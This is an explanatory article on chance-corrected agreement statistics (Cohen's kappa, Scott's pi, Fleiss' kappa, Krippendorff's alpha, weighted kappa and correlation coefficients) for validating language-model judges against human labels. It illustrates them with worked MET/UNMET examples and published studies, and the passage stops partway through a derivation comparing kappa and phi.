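# Chance-corrected agreement statistics for validating language-model judges against humans

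## Checking a language-model judge against human labels

A language-model judge is a large language model (a program that produces text) prompted to grade or compare the outputs of other models. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and simple programs can't check many requirements. A short program can count the words in an answer or look for a keyword, but it cannot reliably tell whether the answer keeps the persona of a tour guide. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge for requirements of this sort. One part of its benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) has 10,003 requirements, of which programs check 2,044 and a judge checks the other 7,959.

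The judge's verdict is also the output of a language model and may be wrong, so researchers validate a judge before they rely on it. People and the judge label the same items, and a statistic summarises how well the two sets of labels match. The choice of statistic matters because a judge that has detected nothing can still score very well on the simplest one.

The running example is a judge that reads an instruction and an answer, then returns MET if the answer complied with the instruction and UNMET if it did not. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses these two labels for judges that check an answer against one criterion at a time. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. An instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e", and a model answers: "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near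 a lone tree." Human annotators found that the answer has two sentences and is grammatical but breaks the letter rule, since "near", "lone" and "tree" all contain an "e". A judge that returned MET for all three requirements would be right about two and miss the only failure.

A human label is a person's verdict on an item. When several people label the same item, researchers often merge their verdicts into one pooled label, using the majority vote for categories and the median or mean for scores. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checked each of its judges on 135 items against the majority label of five domain experts. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), which is closer to the running example, two experts marked whether each of 250 responses complied with a given constraint. Samples of a few hundred items are normal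 because human labels are the expensive part.

People also disagree with one another, which limits the score that any judge can reach against human labels. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, pairs of annotators gave the same label in 88.9% of comparisons, and the judge matched an annotator in 86.7%.

A judge's measured agreement with humans also depends on which people supply the labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores with those of two human panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 for the three experts and between 0.03 and 0.07 for the five crowdworkers, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the report identifies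 the panel.

### Kinds of verdict

Some judges return MET or UNMET, and others give verdicts in a different form. The form determines what counts as a match with a person's verdict, and therefore which statistics make sense.

| Kind of verdict | What the judge returns | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | One of two labels | The answer is MET or UNMET |
| Pairwise, with ties | A preference between two answers, or a tie | Answer A complied better, answer B did, or neither |
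| Ordered score | A grade on a short scale | Compliance of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| Continuous score | Any number in a range | Compliance of 83.5 out of 100 |

When verdicts are binary, the judge and the human either agree or disagree. On an ordered scale, a judge that gives 4 where a person gave 5 is closer than one that gives 1, but a count of exact matches treats both as failures. Continuous scores rarely match exactly, so researchers usually check whether the judge's scores correlate with the human scores.

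Ties complicate the comparison of pairwise verdicts with human labels. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five judges 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order. An answer won only if the judge picked it both times; otherwise the result was a tie. Ties made up between 11.6% and 22.1% of results, depending on the judge. Han and Kim had kept only the pairs for which the user picked a winner, so every tie from a judge counted as a mismatch with the human label, however close the two answers were.

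Researchers often convert a judge's verdicts from one form to another. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) ask their judge for a grade from 1 to 5 and count 4 or 5 as a pass, a threshold they set by hand. A lower threshold would have made the judge more lenient, even with the same model and prompt.

Some judges may also return a label such as "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 invented items, where both the judge and the person sometimes abstain. The judge and the person agree on 71.4% of items if the analyst drops every item with an abstention, on 70% if abstentions count as UNMET, and on 60% if abstentions count as a separate label. In the 24 papers that Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed, authors handled ties, refusals and abstentions in different ways and almost never presented their approach as a deliberate choice.

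### Counting matches and errors

When verdicts are binary, four counts contain all the information in a validation, one for each combination of human label and judge verdict (MET or UNMET). In the table of these counts, called the confusion matrix, two cells count agreements. The other two count the judge's errors, which are violations it accepted and compliant answers it rejected.

Percent agreement, also called raw agreement or exact match, is the share of items on which the two verdicts are the same:

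percent agreement = 100 × (items with the same verdict) ÷ (all items)

Prevalence is the share of items that carry a given human label. If people label 100 answers and mark 95 as MET (complied), the prevalence of MET is 95%. Each row below shows the confusion matrix of one hypothetical judge on those answers.

| Judge | Human MET, judge MET | Human MET, judge UNMET | Human UNMET, judge MET | Human UNMET, judge UNMET | Percent agreement |
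|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "MET" | 95 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 95% |
| Balanced | 91 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 95% |
| Strict | 85 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 90% |

The judge that always returns MET agrees with people 95% of the time, even though it misses all five violations. The balanced judge finds four of the five and gets the same score. The strict judge finds all five but scores lower than either, because it raises ten false alarms while the other judges make only five errors each. Percent agreement counts every item equally, so when one label is rare, performance on that label hardly affects the total. This is the main reason researchers use statistics that discount the agreement expected by chance.

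Published validations come close to this imaginary case. Lee, Koh and colleagues asked judges to label 653 constraints as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated. They chose a small model to write the answers so that there would be a natural mix of successes and failures, but people still marked 555 constraints as satisfied. A judge that always answered "yes" would therefore score 85.0%, and eight of the study's eleven judge runs scored lower. One of the eight was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning switched on, which scored 82.8% but had the best result on a measure that gives the three labels equal weight. Most judges also labelled partly satisfied constraints as "yes" more often than as "partial".

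Goldstein and colleagues' confusion matrices show how an improvement can look like a decline. Their annotators labelled 305 constraint-text pairs, 227 as valid and 78 as invalid. The sample was stratified, partly by an earlier judge's verdicts, so these proportions are not the natural ones. The researchers ran each judge both with the whole document and full request and with only the passage that the constraint governed.

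| Judge and input | Violations caught, of 78 | Valid texts rejected, of 227 | Percent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "valid" | 0 | 0 | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, whole document | 4 | 22 | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, passage only | 49 | 96 | 59.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, whole document | 10 | 3 | 76.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, passage only | 33 | 6 | 83.3% |

Given the whole document, Gemma-4-31B called 292 of the 305 texts valid. Its agreement with the human labels was 76.7%, about two points higher than calling every text valid would score. For Qwen2.5-32B, the shorter input raised the number of violations caught from 4 to 49, but percent agreement fell by more than nine points because the judge also rejected many more valid texts. Whether this makes it a better judge depends on how much each kind of error matters, which percent agreement does not take into account.

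*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) describes the same problem in safety evaluations, where human labels are often lopsided and a judge can score well by always returning the more frequent one. One remedy is to build a balanced sample. For *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraints in long conversations, the researchers paired 500 constraints with 500 tasks and had models write two answers to each pair, one that satisfied the constraint and one that violated it. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores only 50% on such a set. However, an answer written to violate a constraint may do so more obviously than one that fails by accident, and accuracy on a balanced set doesn't directly measure how often the judge will be right on the natural mix of answers.

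### What a validation is for

How much agreement is enough depends on how the verdicts will be used. A developer may need each verdict to be right, or only the average score, or only the ranking of several models. A judge can be good enough for one of these uses but not for another.

Individual verdicts matter when an answer's label determines what happens to it. Goldstein and colleagues use the judged score both as a benchmark result and as the training reward, so training rewards any violation the judge accepts. Their best judge, Gemma-4-31B given only the passage, rejects very few valid texts but accepts 45 of 78 violations, so using it as a filter would keep more than half of the bad texts. Validating a judge for such uses requires the confusion matrix, which shows the two kinds of error separately.

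The average score matters when a developer wants to state how often a model complies. Errors in this average can cancel, because a wrongly accepted answer offsets a wrongly rejected one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) begins with the extreme case of a judge that calls every answer correct, and so reports a perfect score however many answers are wrong. It then considers a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. In the running example, this second judge would behave as follows.

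| Answers that complied | Answers the judge labels MET | Percent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 95% | 87% | 89% |

The judge overrates a weak model and underrates a strong one. When the model's true score is 75%, the judge's average is exactly right even though 15 in 100 verdicts are wrong. When the true score is 95%, percent agreement is at its highest, but the average is eight points too low. Percent agreement is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the average. Lee, Zeng and colleagues propose having people and the judge label the same calibration set, estimating the judge's two error rates from it, and using those rates to adjust the raw score.

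Changing the judge can shift scores substantially even when the answers stay the same. Xu and colleagues had three judges score identical responses from 14 models. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 94 to 96% of requirements, but much of that agreement could arise by chance because about 90% of requirements passed under every judge. A task passes only if all its requirements are met, so small differences on single requirements can add up to larger differences in task pass rates. The average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. That gap of about seven points is far larger than the 1.8-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6.

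Errors of this sort can leave a ranking unchanged if they affect all models alike. The imaginary judge in the last table shrinks the true gap between the weakest and strongest models from 45 points to 27, but it keeps the models in order. Xu and colleagues similarly found that their three judges ranked the 14 models almost identically. But they compared the judges only with each other, which would not reveal an error common to all three.

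Han and Kim ranked nine models by the votes of Chatbot Arena users and again by each judge's verdicts, then compared the order of all 36 pairs of models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reversed two pairs relative to the voters, two larger Claude models reversed six, and GPT-6 Luna reversed 15, close to the 18 expected from a random order. Chance-corrected agreement with the voters on single verdicts was poor for all five judges, including the two that ranked the models well. Noise in the votes may explain part of this, since each pair of answers received only one vote, and such noise largely averages out in a ranking.

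Rankings can be wrong when the judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the answer. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. The judges were fairly good at telling right answers from wrong ones when Qwen 2.5 7B wrote them, but much worse when Gemma 3 12B did. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models then gave a confident but wrong estimate of which model was better.

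The result also depends on which models are compared. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on evaluating search systems, observes that a judge reproduces a human ranking more easily when there are many systems and they differ widely in quality. A judge that scores well on such a ranking may still be unable to separate the few best systems, which is often the comparison developers care about.

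## How chance-corrected agreement is calculated

Percent agreement gave 95% to the imaginary judge that returned MET for every answer. Chance-corrected statistics compare the observed agreement with the agreement to expect if both raters had given their verdicts without regard to the item. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, survey these statistics and show that the best-known ones share a formula and differ only in how they define chance:

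chance-corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The bottom of the fraction is the largest improvement on chance that any judge could make, and the top is the improvement this judge made. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 items:

| | Judge MET | Judge UNMET | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human MET | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Human UNMET | 20 | 30 | 50 |
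| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 40 + 30 = 70 items, so observed agreement is 0.70. Jacob Cohen, who introduced kappa in 1960, calculated chance agreement from each rater's own verdict rates. The person returned MET for 50% of items and the judge for 60%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would return MET on 0.50 × 0.60 = 30% of items and both would return UNMET on 0.50 × 0.40 = 20%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and

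Cohen's kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

The judge made 20 of the 50 percentage points of improvement that were available.

McHugh (2012), in *Interrater Reliability*, objects that this calculation describes raters who guess on every item, which trained raters don't do. McHugh advises researchers to rely on percent agreement when little guessing is likely. That advice is risky for language-model judges, because a judge that always returns MET isn't guessing, yet its verdicts contain no information about the answers. It is safer to treat chance agreement as a baseline, the agreement expected from the judge's and the human's verdict rates if their verdicts were unrelated.

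### What 1, 0 and negative values mean

A value of 1 means that the raters agreed on every item, and a value of 0 means that they agreed as often as chance predicts. Chance agreement can be high. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a University of York teaching page, gives an example of two observers who agree on 68% of subjects although their ratings are independent.

The judge that always returns MET also gets 0. People marked 95% of the answers as MET and the judge marked 100%, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, the same as observed agreement. Any judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0 on Cohen's kappa, however common that verdict is among the human labels. The balanced judge from the same example, which also agreed with people 95% of the time, gets 0.59. The strict judge agreed with people only 90% of the time but still gets 0.46.

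A negative kappa means that the raters agreed less often than chance predicts. If half of the human labels are MET and a judge reverses every one, observed agreement is 0, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is −1. If 90% of the human labels are MET, the same reversal gives a kappa of −0.22, because chance agreement is 0.18. The lowest possible value is −chance ÷ (1 − chance), which varies between datasets. McHugh treats a large negative value as a sign of a serious problem with the raters or their instructions. In a judge validation, it also makes sense to check whether the code has swapped the two labels.

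Unless agreement is perfect, kappa is lower than percent agreement. The size of the drop is easy to work out when people label half of the items MET and half UNMET. Suppose the judge returns MET at some rate *q*. Chance agreement is 0.5 × *q* + 0.5 × (1 − *q*), which equals 0.5 whatever *q* is, and the formula becomes

kappa = (agreement − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 2 × agreement − 1.

When chance agreement is 50%, raw agreement of 70% gives a kappa of 0.40, 85% gives 0.70 and 95% gives 0.90. A judge with 85% agreement and a judge with a kappa of 0.70 may therefore be equally good, though a reader comparing the two figures could easily think the second judge is worse. When one label is much more common than the others, chance agreement is usually higher, so the same 85% gives a lower kappa.

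### Whose verdict rates define chance

William Scott had proposed a different definition of chance in 1955. Scott's pi uses one set of rates for both raters, the average of their own. In the example the average MET rate is 55%, so chance agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and

Scott's pi = (0.70 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505) = 0.394.

Scott's chance agreement is never lower than Cohen's, so pi is never higher than kappa. With two labels, the gap between the two chance figures is half the square of the difference in MET rates. Here the rates differ by 0.10, so the gap is 0.005. If the rates are equal, the two statistics are identical.

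The next table keeps the 70 agreements from the example and changes only which rater returned MET on the other 30 items.

| Items where only the human returned MET | Items where only the judge returned MET | Human MET rate | Judge MET rate | Cohen's kappa | Scott's pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 55% | 55% | 0.394 | 0.394 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 60% | 0.400 | 0.394 |
| 0 | 30 | 40% | 70% | 0.444 | 0.394 |

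Cohen's kappa rises as the judge becomes more lenient than the person, even if the number of agreements stays the same. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, call this the bias problem. Because of it, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, switched from Cohen's kappa, which they had used in an earlier version of the paper, to Scott's pi. They reasoned that Cohen's chance term adjusts for average differences between the raters, and that those differences are part of what a validation should measure. A judge that returns MET 70% of the time when a person does so 40% of the time is making a systematic error, and it seems odd for the chance correction to offset any of it.

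Di Eugenio and Glass nevertheless prefer Cohen's version when the same few people label every item, because those people rarely use each label at the same rate as one another. They recommend also reporting Scott's version and 2 × agreement − 1.

Artstein and Poesio think both camps have overstated the problem. Scott's pi doesn't require raters to have similar rates, as some critics believed. Cohen's kappa doesn't penalise raters for being alike, because observed and chance agreement come from the same labels and usually change together. They would choose between the two statistics according to purpose. Scott's pi suits a researcher who wants to know whether other raters following the same instructions would reproduce the labels, since any systematic difference between raters makes the labels less reproducible. Cohen's kappa better indicates how far to trust the labels on which two particular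 raters agree. They compare this to taking advice from two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist. The two seldom agree, but when both recommend a stock, their advice deserves more confidence than the same advice from two optimists.

Neither purpose quite fits validating a judge, where one rater is the reference and the other is being tested. On balanced labels, the always-MET judge gets a Cohen's kappa of 0 and a Scott's pi of −0.33. Zero is sensible for a judge that cannot tell one answer from another, and a negative score makes sense if its extreme leniency should also count against it. The choice matters little for most real judges. Artstein and Poesio report that the two statistics are usually close, and they differ by 0.006 in the example. Comparing the two MET rates shows more directly whether a judge is lenient.

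### Fleiss' kappa and panels of people

Many validations have three or more people label each item. In 1971 Joseph Fleiss extended Scott's pi to panels of this kind by counting pairs of raters. If *m* raters return MET for an item and *u* return UNMET, out of *R* raters in all, the agreement on that item is

(*m*(*m* − 1) + *u*(*u* − 1)) ÷ (*R*(*R* − 1)).

When two people out of three return MET, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, and the formula gives 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33. When four out of five do, it gives 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60. Observed agreement is the average of this figure over all items. Chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each label among all the panel's verdicts. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, three people label 100 items, and 30% of their 300 verdicts are one label and 70% the other, so chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. The usual ratio then gives Fleiss'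 kappa. With two raters, Fleiss' kappa is the same as Scott's pi, so it is 0.394 in the 40/10/20/30 example.

The name "Fleiss's kappa" has confused people for decades because the statistic doesn't use Cohen's definition of chance. Davies and Fleiss published a true extension of Cohen's kappa to more than two raters in 1982. Artstein and Poesio show that the difference between the two statistics shrinks as the number of raters grows.

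Fleiss' kappa uses only the number of raters who chose each label, not who they were. That is reasonable for measuring how well people with the same training and instructions agree. Di Eugenio and Glass point out that it works even when different people label different items. But a language-model judge isn't interchangeable with the people who check it, so pooling its labels with theirs gives a result that doesn't show how well the judge matches them.

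van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, provide a real case. They had five language models and one human expert answer yes-or-no checklist questions about published research papers, such as whether a paper reports the size of each group it identified. (The models were grading papers written by people, but the statistics work in the same way as for a judge of model outputs.) The researchers reported Cohen's kappa between each model and the expert, and also Fleiss' kappa for all six raters together.

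| Subject of the papers | Fleiss' kappa, all six raters | Average Cohen's kappa, model and expert | Range over the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educational achievement | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.51 to 0.67 |
| Adolescent delinquency | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.41 to 0.72 |
| Post-traumatic stress, revised checklist | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.42 to 0.73 |
| Post-traumatic stress, original checklist | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.31 to 0.52 |

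The pooled figure is higher than the average model's agreement with the expert in every row. Six raters form 15 pairs, of which only five include the expert and the other ten compare two models. Fleiss' kappa is close to the average of the 15 pairwise kappas when the raters have similar verdict rates. If that holds roughly here, the models agreed with each other at about 0.65 on the delinquency papers, and with the expert at 0.54.

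In these data the pooled figure is at most 0.08 too high as a measure of agreement with the expert, but in other data it could be much further off. For example, five models might always give identical verdicts, half of them MET, while a person also returns MET half the time but independently of the models. All ten model pairs would then agree on every item, and the five pairs with the person would agree on half of the items. Observed agreement would be (10 × 1 + 5 × 0.5) ÷ 15 = 0.83, chance agreement would be 0.50, and Fleiss' kappa would be 0.67, even though each model's kappa with the person would be 0.

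The pooled figure also hides differences between models. On the post-traumatic stress papers with the revised checklist, GPT-5 mini's agreement with the expert was 0.73, while Magistral Small's was only 0.42. When there are several people and one judge, researchers can avoid both problems by calculating Fleiss' kappa for the people alone and Cohen's kappa between the judge and each person.

### Krippendorff's alpha

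Klaus Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For plain labels such as MET and UNMET, Krippendorff's alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. They differ slightly in how they calculate expected disagreement. In the example, the two raters gave 200 verdicts, 110 MET and 90 UNMET. In Scott's pi, expected disagreement is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random differ if the first is put back before the second is drawn, which is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495. In alpha, the first verdict is not put back, so the second comes from the remaining 199 and the chance of a difference rises to 2 × 110 × 90 ÷ (200 × 199) = 0.4975. Observed disagreement is 0.30, so alpha is 1 − 0.30 ÷ 0.4975 = 0.397.

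Rao and Callison-Burch give the exact relation for binary verdicts when every rater has labelled every item:

alpha = Fleiss' kappa + (1 − Fleiss' kappa) ÷ (number of items × number of raters)

In the example, this is 0.394 + 0.606 ÷ 200 = 0.397. With a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, 100 items and three raters, the difference is 0.0013. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend reporting just one of the two, since the other will be nearly equal and so adds no evidence.

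Alpha is more useful when some ratings are missing, because it can include any item that at least two raters labelled. Researchers can also choose how to measure the distance between two verdicts. For numerical scores they usually use the squared difference, and alpha then compares how much the scores vary within each item with how much they vary overall.

### Weighted kappa for ordered scores

Cohen's original kappa treats every disagreement alike, just as a count of exact matches does. In 1968 Cohen published a weighted version, which Rao and Callison-Burch recommend for ordered scores. The researcher assigns a distance to every pair of scores, from 0 for a match to 1 for the largest disagreement, and then calculates

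weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed distance ÷ average distance expected by chance).

The expected distance comes from each rater's own rates, as in ordinary kappa. If every mismatch has a distance of 1, the result is ordinary kappa, so weighting changes nothing on binary labels.

Two sets of distances are common. Linear weights grow in proportion to the number of steps between the scores, and quadratic weights grow with the square of that number. On a five-point scale, scores one step apart have a distance of 0.25 with linear weights and 0.0625 with quadratic weights.

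The choice can change the result a great deal. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analyse the diagnoses that two neurologists, one from Winnipeg and one from New Orleans, gave to 149 patients in Winnipeg. Each neurologist sorted the patients into four classes: certain, probable, possible, and doubtful or no multiple sclerosis. They chose the same class for 64 patients, or 43%. For another 64 patients they were one class apart, and for only four did one choose the first class and the other the last. These counts give the following values:

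| Weights | Distance for one, two and three steps | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 0.21 |
| Linear | 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.38 |
| Quadratic | 0.11, 0.44, 1 | 0.52 |

All three values describe the same diagnoses, and quadratic weights give the highest because most of the disagreements were near misses. For a judge that grades answers from 1 to 5, quadratic weights make sense if a one-point error does little harm. They make less sense when 4 and 5 count as a pass and 3 as a fail, as in Goldstein and colleagues' benchmark, because a one-point error can then reverse the outcome. A weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the researchers also state the weights.

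### Verbal labels for kappa

Researchers often translate a kappa into a word such as "moderate" or "substantial". The most common scale comes from Landis and Koch's paper on the neurologists. They wanted consistent names for the strength of agreement in their example. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and did not base them on any study of how much disagreement is harmful.

McHugh proposed a stricter scale for health research. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study of how consistently people classify blood-flow recordings, applied both scales to the same data.

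| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Minimal |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Weak |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Moderate |
| 0.81 to 0.90 | Almost perfect | Strong |
| Above 0.90 | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch also call values from 0 to 0.20 "slight" and negative values "poor". McHugh's boundaries are slightly lower than the table shows. "Weak" begins at exactly 0.40 and "moderate" at exactly 0.60.

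McHugh gives two arguments for the stricter scale. The first is that when two raters disagree, at least one must be wrong, so 61% agreement means that almost 40% of the data are faulty. That is a fair warning about percent agreement, but kappa is on a different scale. The second is an analogy with correlation, where the square of the coefficient gives the share of variation in one variable that the other explains. McHugh squares kappa to estimate the share of accurate data, so a kappa of 0.60 would mean that 36% of the data are accurate. On balanced binary labels, however, a kappa of 0.60 means that the raters agreed on 80% of items. McHugh may be right that medicine needs a high standard, but squaring kappa doesn't establish how high that standard should be.

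Artstein and Poesio describe a third convention, common in research on language, under which 0.80 counts as good reliability and 0.67 is enough for tentative conclusions. Both figures come from Krippendorff, who offered the lower one very cautiously and later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". In an example from Di Eugenio and Glass, two people label 150 items and agree on 125. Cohen's kappa is 0.672 and Scott's version is 0.663, so whether the labels meet the 0.67 cutoff depends on the definition of chance agreement.

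The choice of scale can also change how strong the agreement in a validation appears. Van der Kuil and colleagues used Landis and Koch's labels to describe their models' agreement with the expert on the revised checklist as moderate to substantial. On McHugh's scale, the same results are weak to moderate.

Sampling error makes the words less dependable still. McHugh gives an approximate standard error for kappa:

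√(agreement × (1 − agreement) ÷ (items × (1 − chance agreement)²))

For the 40/10/20/30 example, the standard error is √(0.21 ÷ 25) = 0.092, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.58, so a hundred items are too few to tell whether the judge's agreement is "fair" or "moderate". The true uncertainty is often larger, because judges commonly check several criteria for each answer and one misreading can make several verdicts wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend estimating the interval by repeatedly resampling whole answers, so that verdicts about the same answer stay together.

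## What correlation shows and what it misses

When a judge gives grades or numbers, researchers often report one or more correlations instead of kappa. Correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a judge can correlate perfectly with people without ever giving the same score they do.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's *r* uses deviations from an average. For each item, it compares how far the human score lies from the average human score with how far the judge's score lies from the judge's own average:

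Pearson's *r* = sum of (human deviation × judge deviation) ÷ √(sum of squared human deviations × sum of squared judge deviations)

The result is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear relation.

Spearman's rho is Pearson's *r* calculated on ranks instead of scores. For *n* items without ties, it simplifies to

Spearman's rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1)).

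Kendall's tau looks at pairs of items. A pair is concordant if both raters put the same item higher, and discordant if they put different items higher. Without ties, tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of all pairs. A version called tau-b allows for ties:

tau-b = (concordant − discordant) ÷ √(pairs the human did not tie × pairs the judge did not tie)

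Suppose people score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge that scores out of 100 gives them 10, 20, 30 and 100. Rho and tau are both 1 because the order is the same, but *r* is 0.89 because the gap before the judge's last score is much larger than the others. If the judge instead swaps the top two answers, rho is 0.80 and tau is 0.67. Both values describe the same ranking, so a reader can't compare two judges if one paper reports rho and another reports tau.

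### A constant difference in strictness

Suppose that people score four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, always one point too high. The human average is 2.5 and the judge's is 3.5, so both sets of scores deviate from their own averages by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and *r* is exactly 1. Subtracting each rater's average removes the difference in strictness. Rho and tau are also 1, because adding a point to every score doesn't change the order.

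Exact agreement is 0. Each rater uses four scores once each, and they share the scores 2, 3 and 4, so chance agreement is 3 × 0.25² = 0.1875 and

Cohen's kappa = (0 − 0.1875) ÷ (1 − 0.1875) = −0.23.

Kappa with quadratic weights gives partial credit for near misses. The average squared difference between the raters is 1, and it would be 3.5 if the scores were paired at random, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1 ÷ 3.5 = 0.71. The table compares this judge with one that matches the human scores on two answers and swaps the scores of the other two.

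| Judge's scores (people gave 1, 2, 3, 4) | Pearson's *r* | Kendall's tau | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Quadratic kappa | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0% | −0.23 | 0.71 | 1 point |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.5 points |

The second judge is closer to people on every measure except the correlations. Quadratic kappa penalizes the first judge's constant difference from the human scores, but 0.71 is still high for a judge that never gave the right score.

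Correlation also doesn't detect when the judge uses a narrower range of scores than people do. If people score four answers 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 and the judge scores them 45, 50, 55 and 60, *r* is again 1. With a pass mark of 50, people would pass two of these answers and the judge would pass three.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, a 2026 paper on small judges that run locally, reports two measures of the difference between judge and human scores. The mean absolute error is the average size of the difference, and the signed bias is the average difference with its sign kept.

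| Judge | Pearson's *r* (95% interval) | Mean absolute error (95% interval) | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.41) | 27.7 (25.7 to 29.9) | +23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.34 (0.18 to 0.49) | 18.6 (17.0 to 20.5) | +9.5 |

The intervals for *r* overlap almost entirely, so correlation gives little reason to prefer either judge. Their errors clearly differ, and most of LLaMA's error comes from scoring too high.

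Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, designed a two-step test to address this weakness. They had 54 judges score 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right, and compared the scores with those of three human annotators. In the first step, 36 judges reached the required correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The second step compared each judge's Cohen's kappa with the kappa between the annotators, and 27 of the 36 passed with a cutoff of one standard deviation from the human average. With a cutoff of 1.96 standard deviations, 33 would have passed. Correlation alone would have accepted some weaker judges, but on this three-point scale most judges that correlated strongly with people also agreed with them about as often as people agreed with each other.

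### Five names for one number

When both raters use exactly two labels, Pearson's *r*, Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal, a classical result that Rao and Callison-Burch set out for judges. A paper that reports three of these coefficients is therefore repeating one result, though it may look as if three measures confirm each other.

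Phi is the name for Pearson's *r* on binary data, and the Matthews coefficient has the same formula. Spearman's rho, which is Pearson's *r* computed on ranks, also has the same value on binary data. Ranking gives all the UNMET answers one average rank and all the MET answers a higher one, and Pearson's *r* doesn't change when two values are replaced by two others in the same order.

Kendall's tau-b takes a little more work. In the earlier example with 100 items, both raters returned MET for 40 answers and UNMET for 30, only the human returned MET for 10, and only the judge did for 20. A concordant pair needs one answer that both called MET and one that both called UNMET, so there are 40 × 30 = 1,200. A discordant pair needs one answer from each kind of disagreement, which gives 10 × 20 = 200. The human separated 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs and the judge separated 60 × 40 = 2,400. Therefore

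tau-b = (1,200 − 200) ÷ √(2,500 × 2,400) = 0.408,

and the formula for phi contains exactly the same numbers.

The equality fails if a judge gives every answer the same label. The denominator is then 0, so all five coefficients are undefined, while Cohen's kappa is 0. When this happens for a criterion, Rao and Callison-Burch advise researchers to report the counts and mark the coefficient as not available, since dropping the criterion or entering a zero would hide the problem. The equality also fails with a third label such as "cannot assess", and it doesn't apply to grades from 1 to 5, where the three correlations can differ.

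### Why kappa is never larger than phi

Cohen's kappa for the same 100 items was 0.400, slightly below phi's 0.408. The two have nearly the same formula. Let *a* be the number of answers that both raters called MET, *d* the number that both called UNMET, and *b* and *c* the two kinds of disagreement. Two products of the raters' totals are also needed:

*X* = human MET total × judge UNMET total

*Y* = human UNMET total × judge MET total

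Multiplying the top and bottom of kappa's usual formula by the square of the number of items, and cancelling, gives

Cohen's kappa = (*ad* − *bc*) ÷ ((*X* + *Y*) ÷ 2)

phi = (*ad* − *bc*) ÷ √(*XY*).

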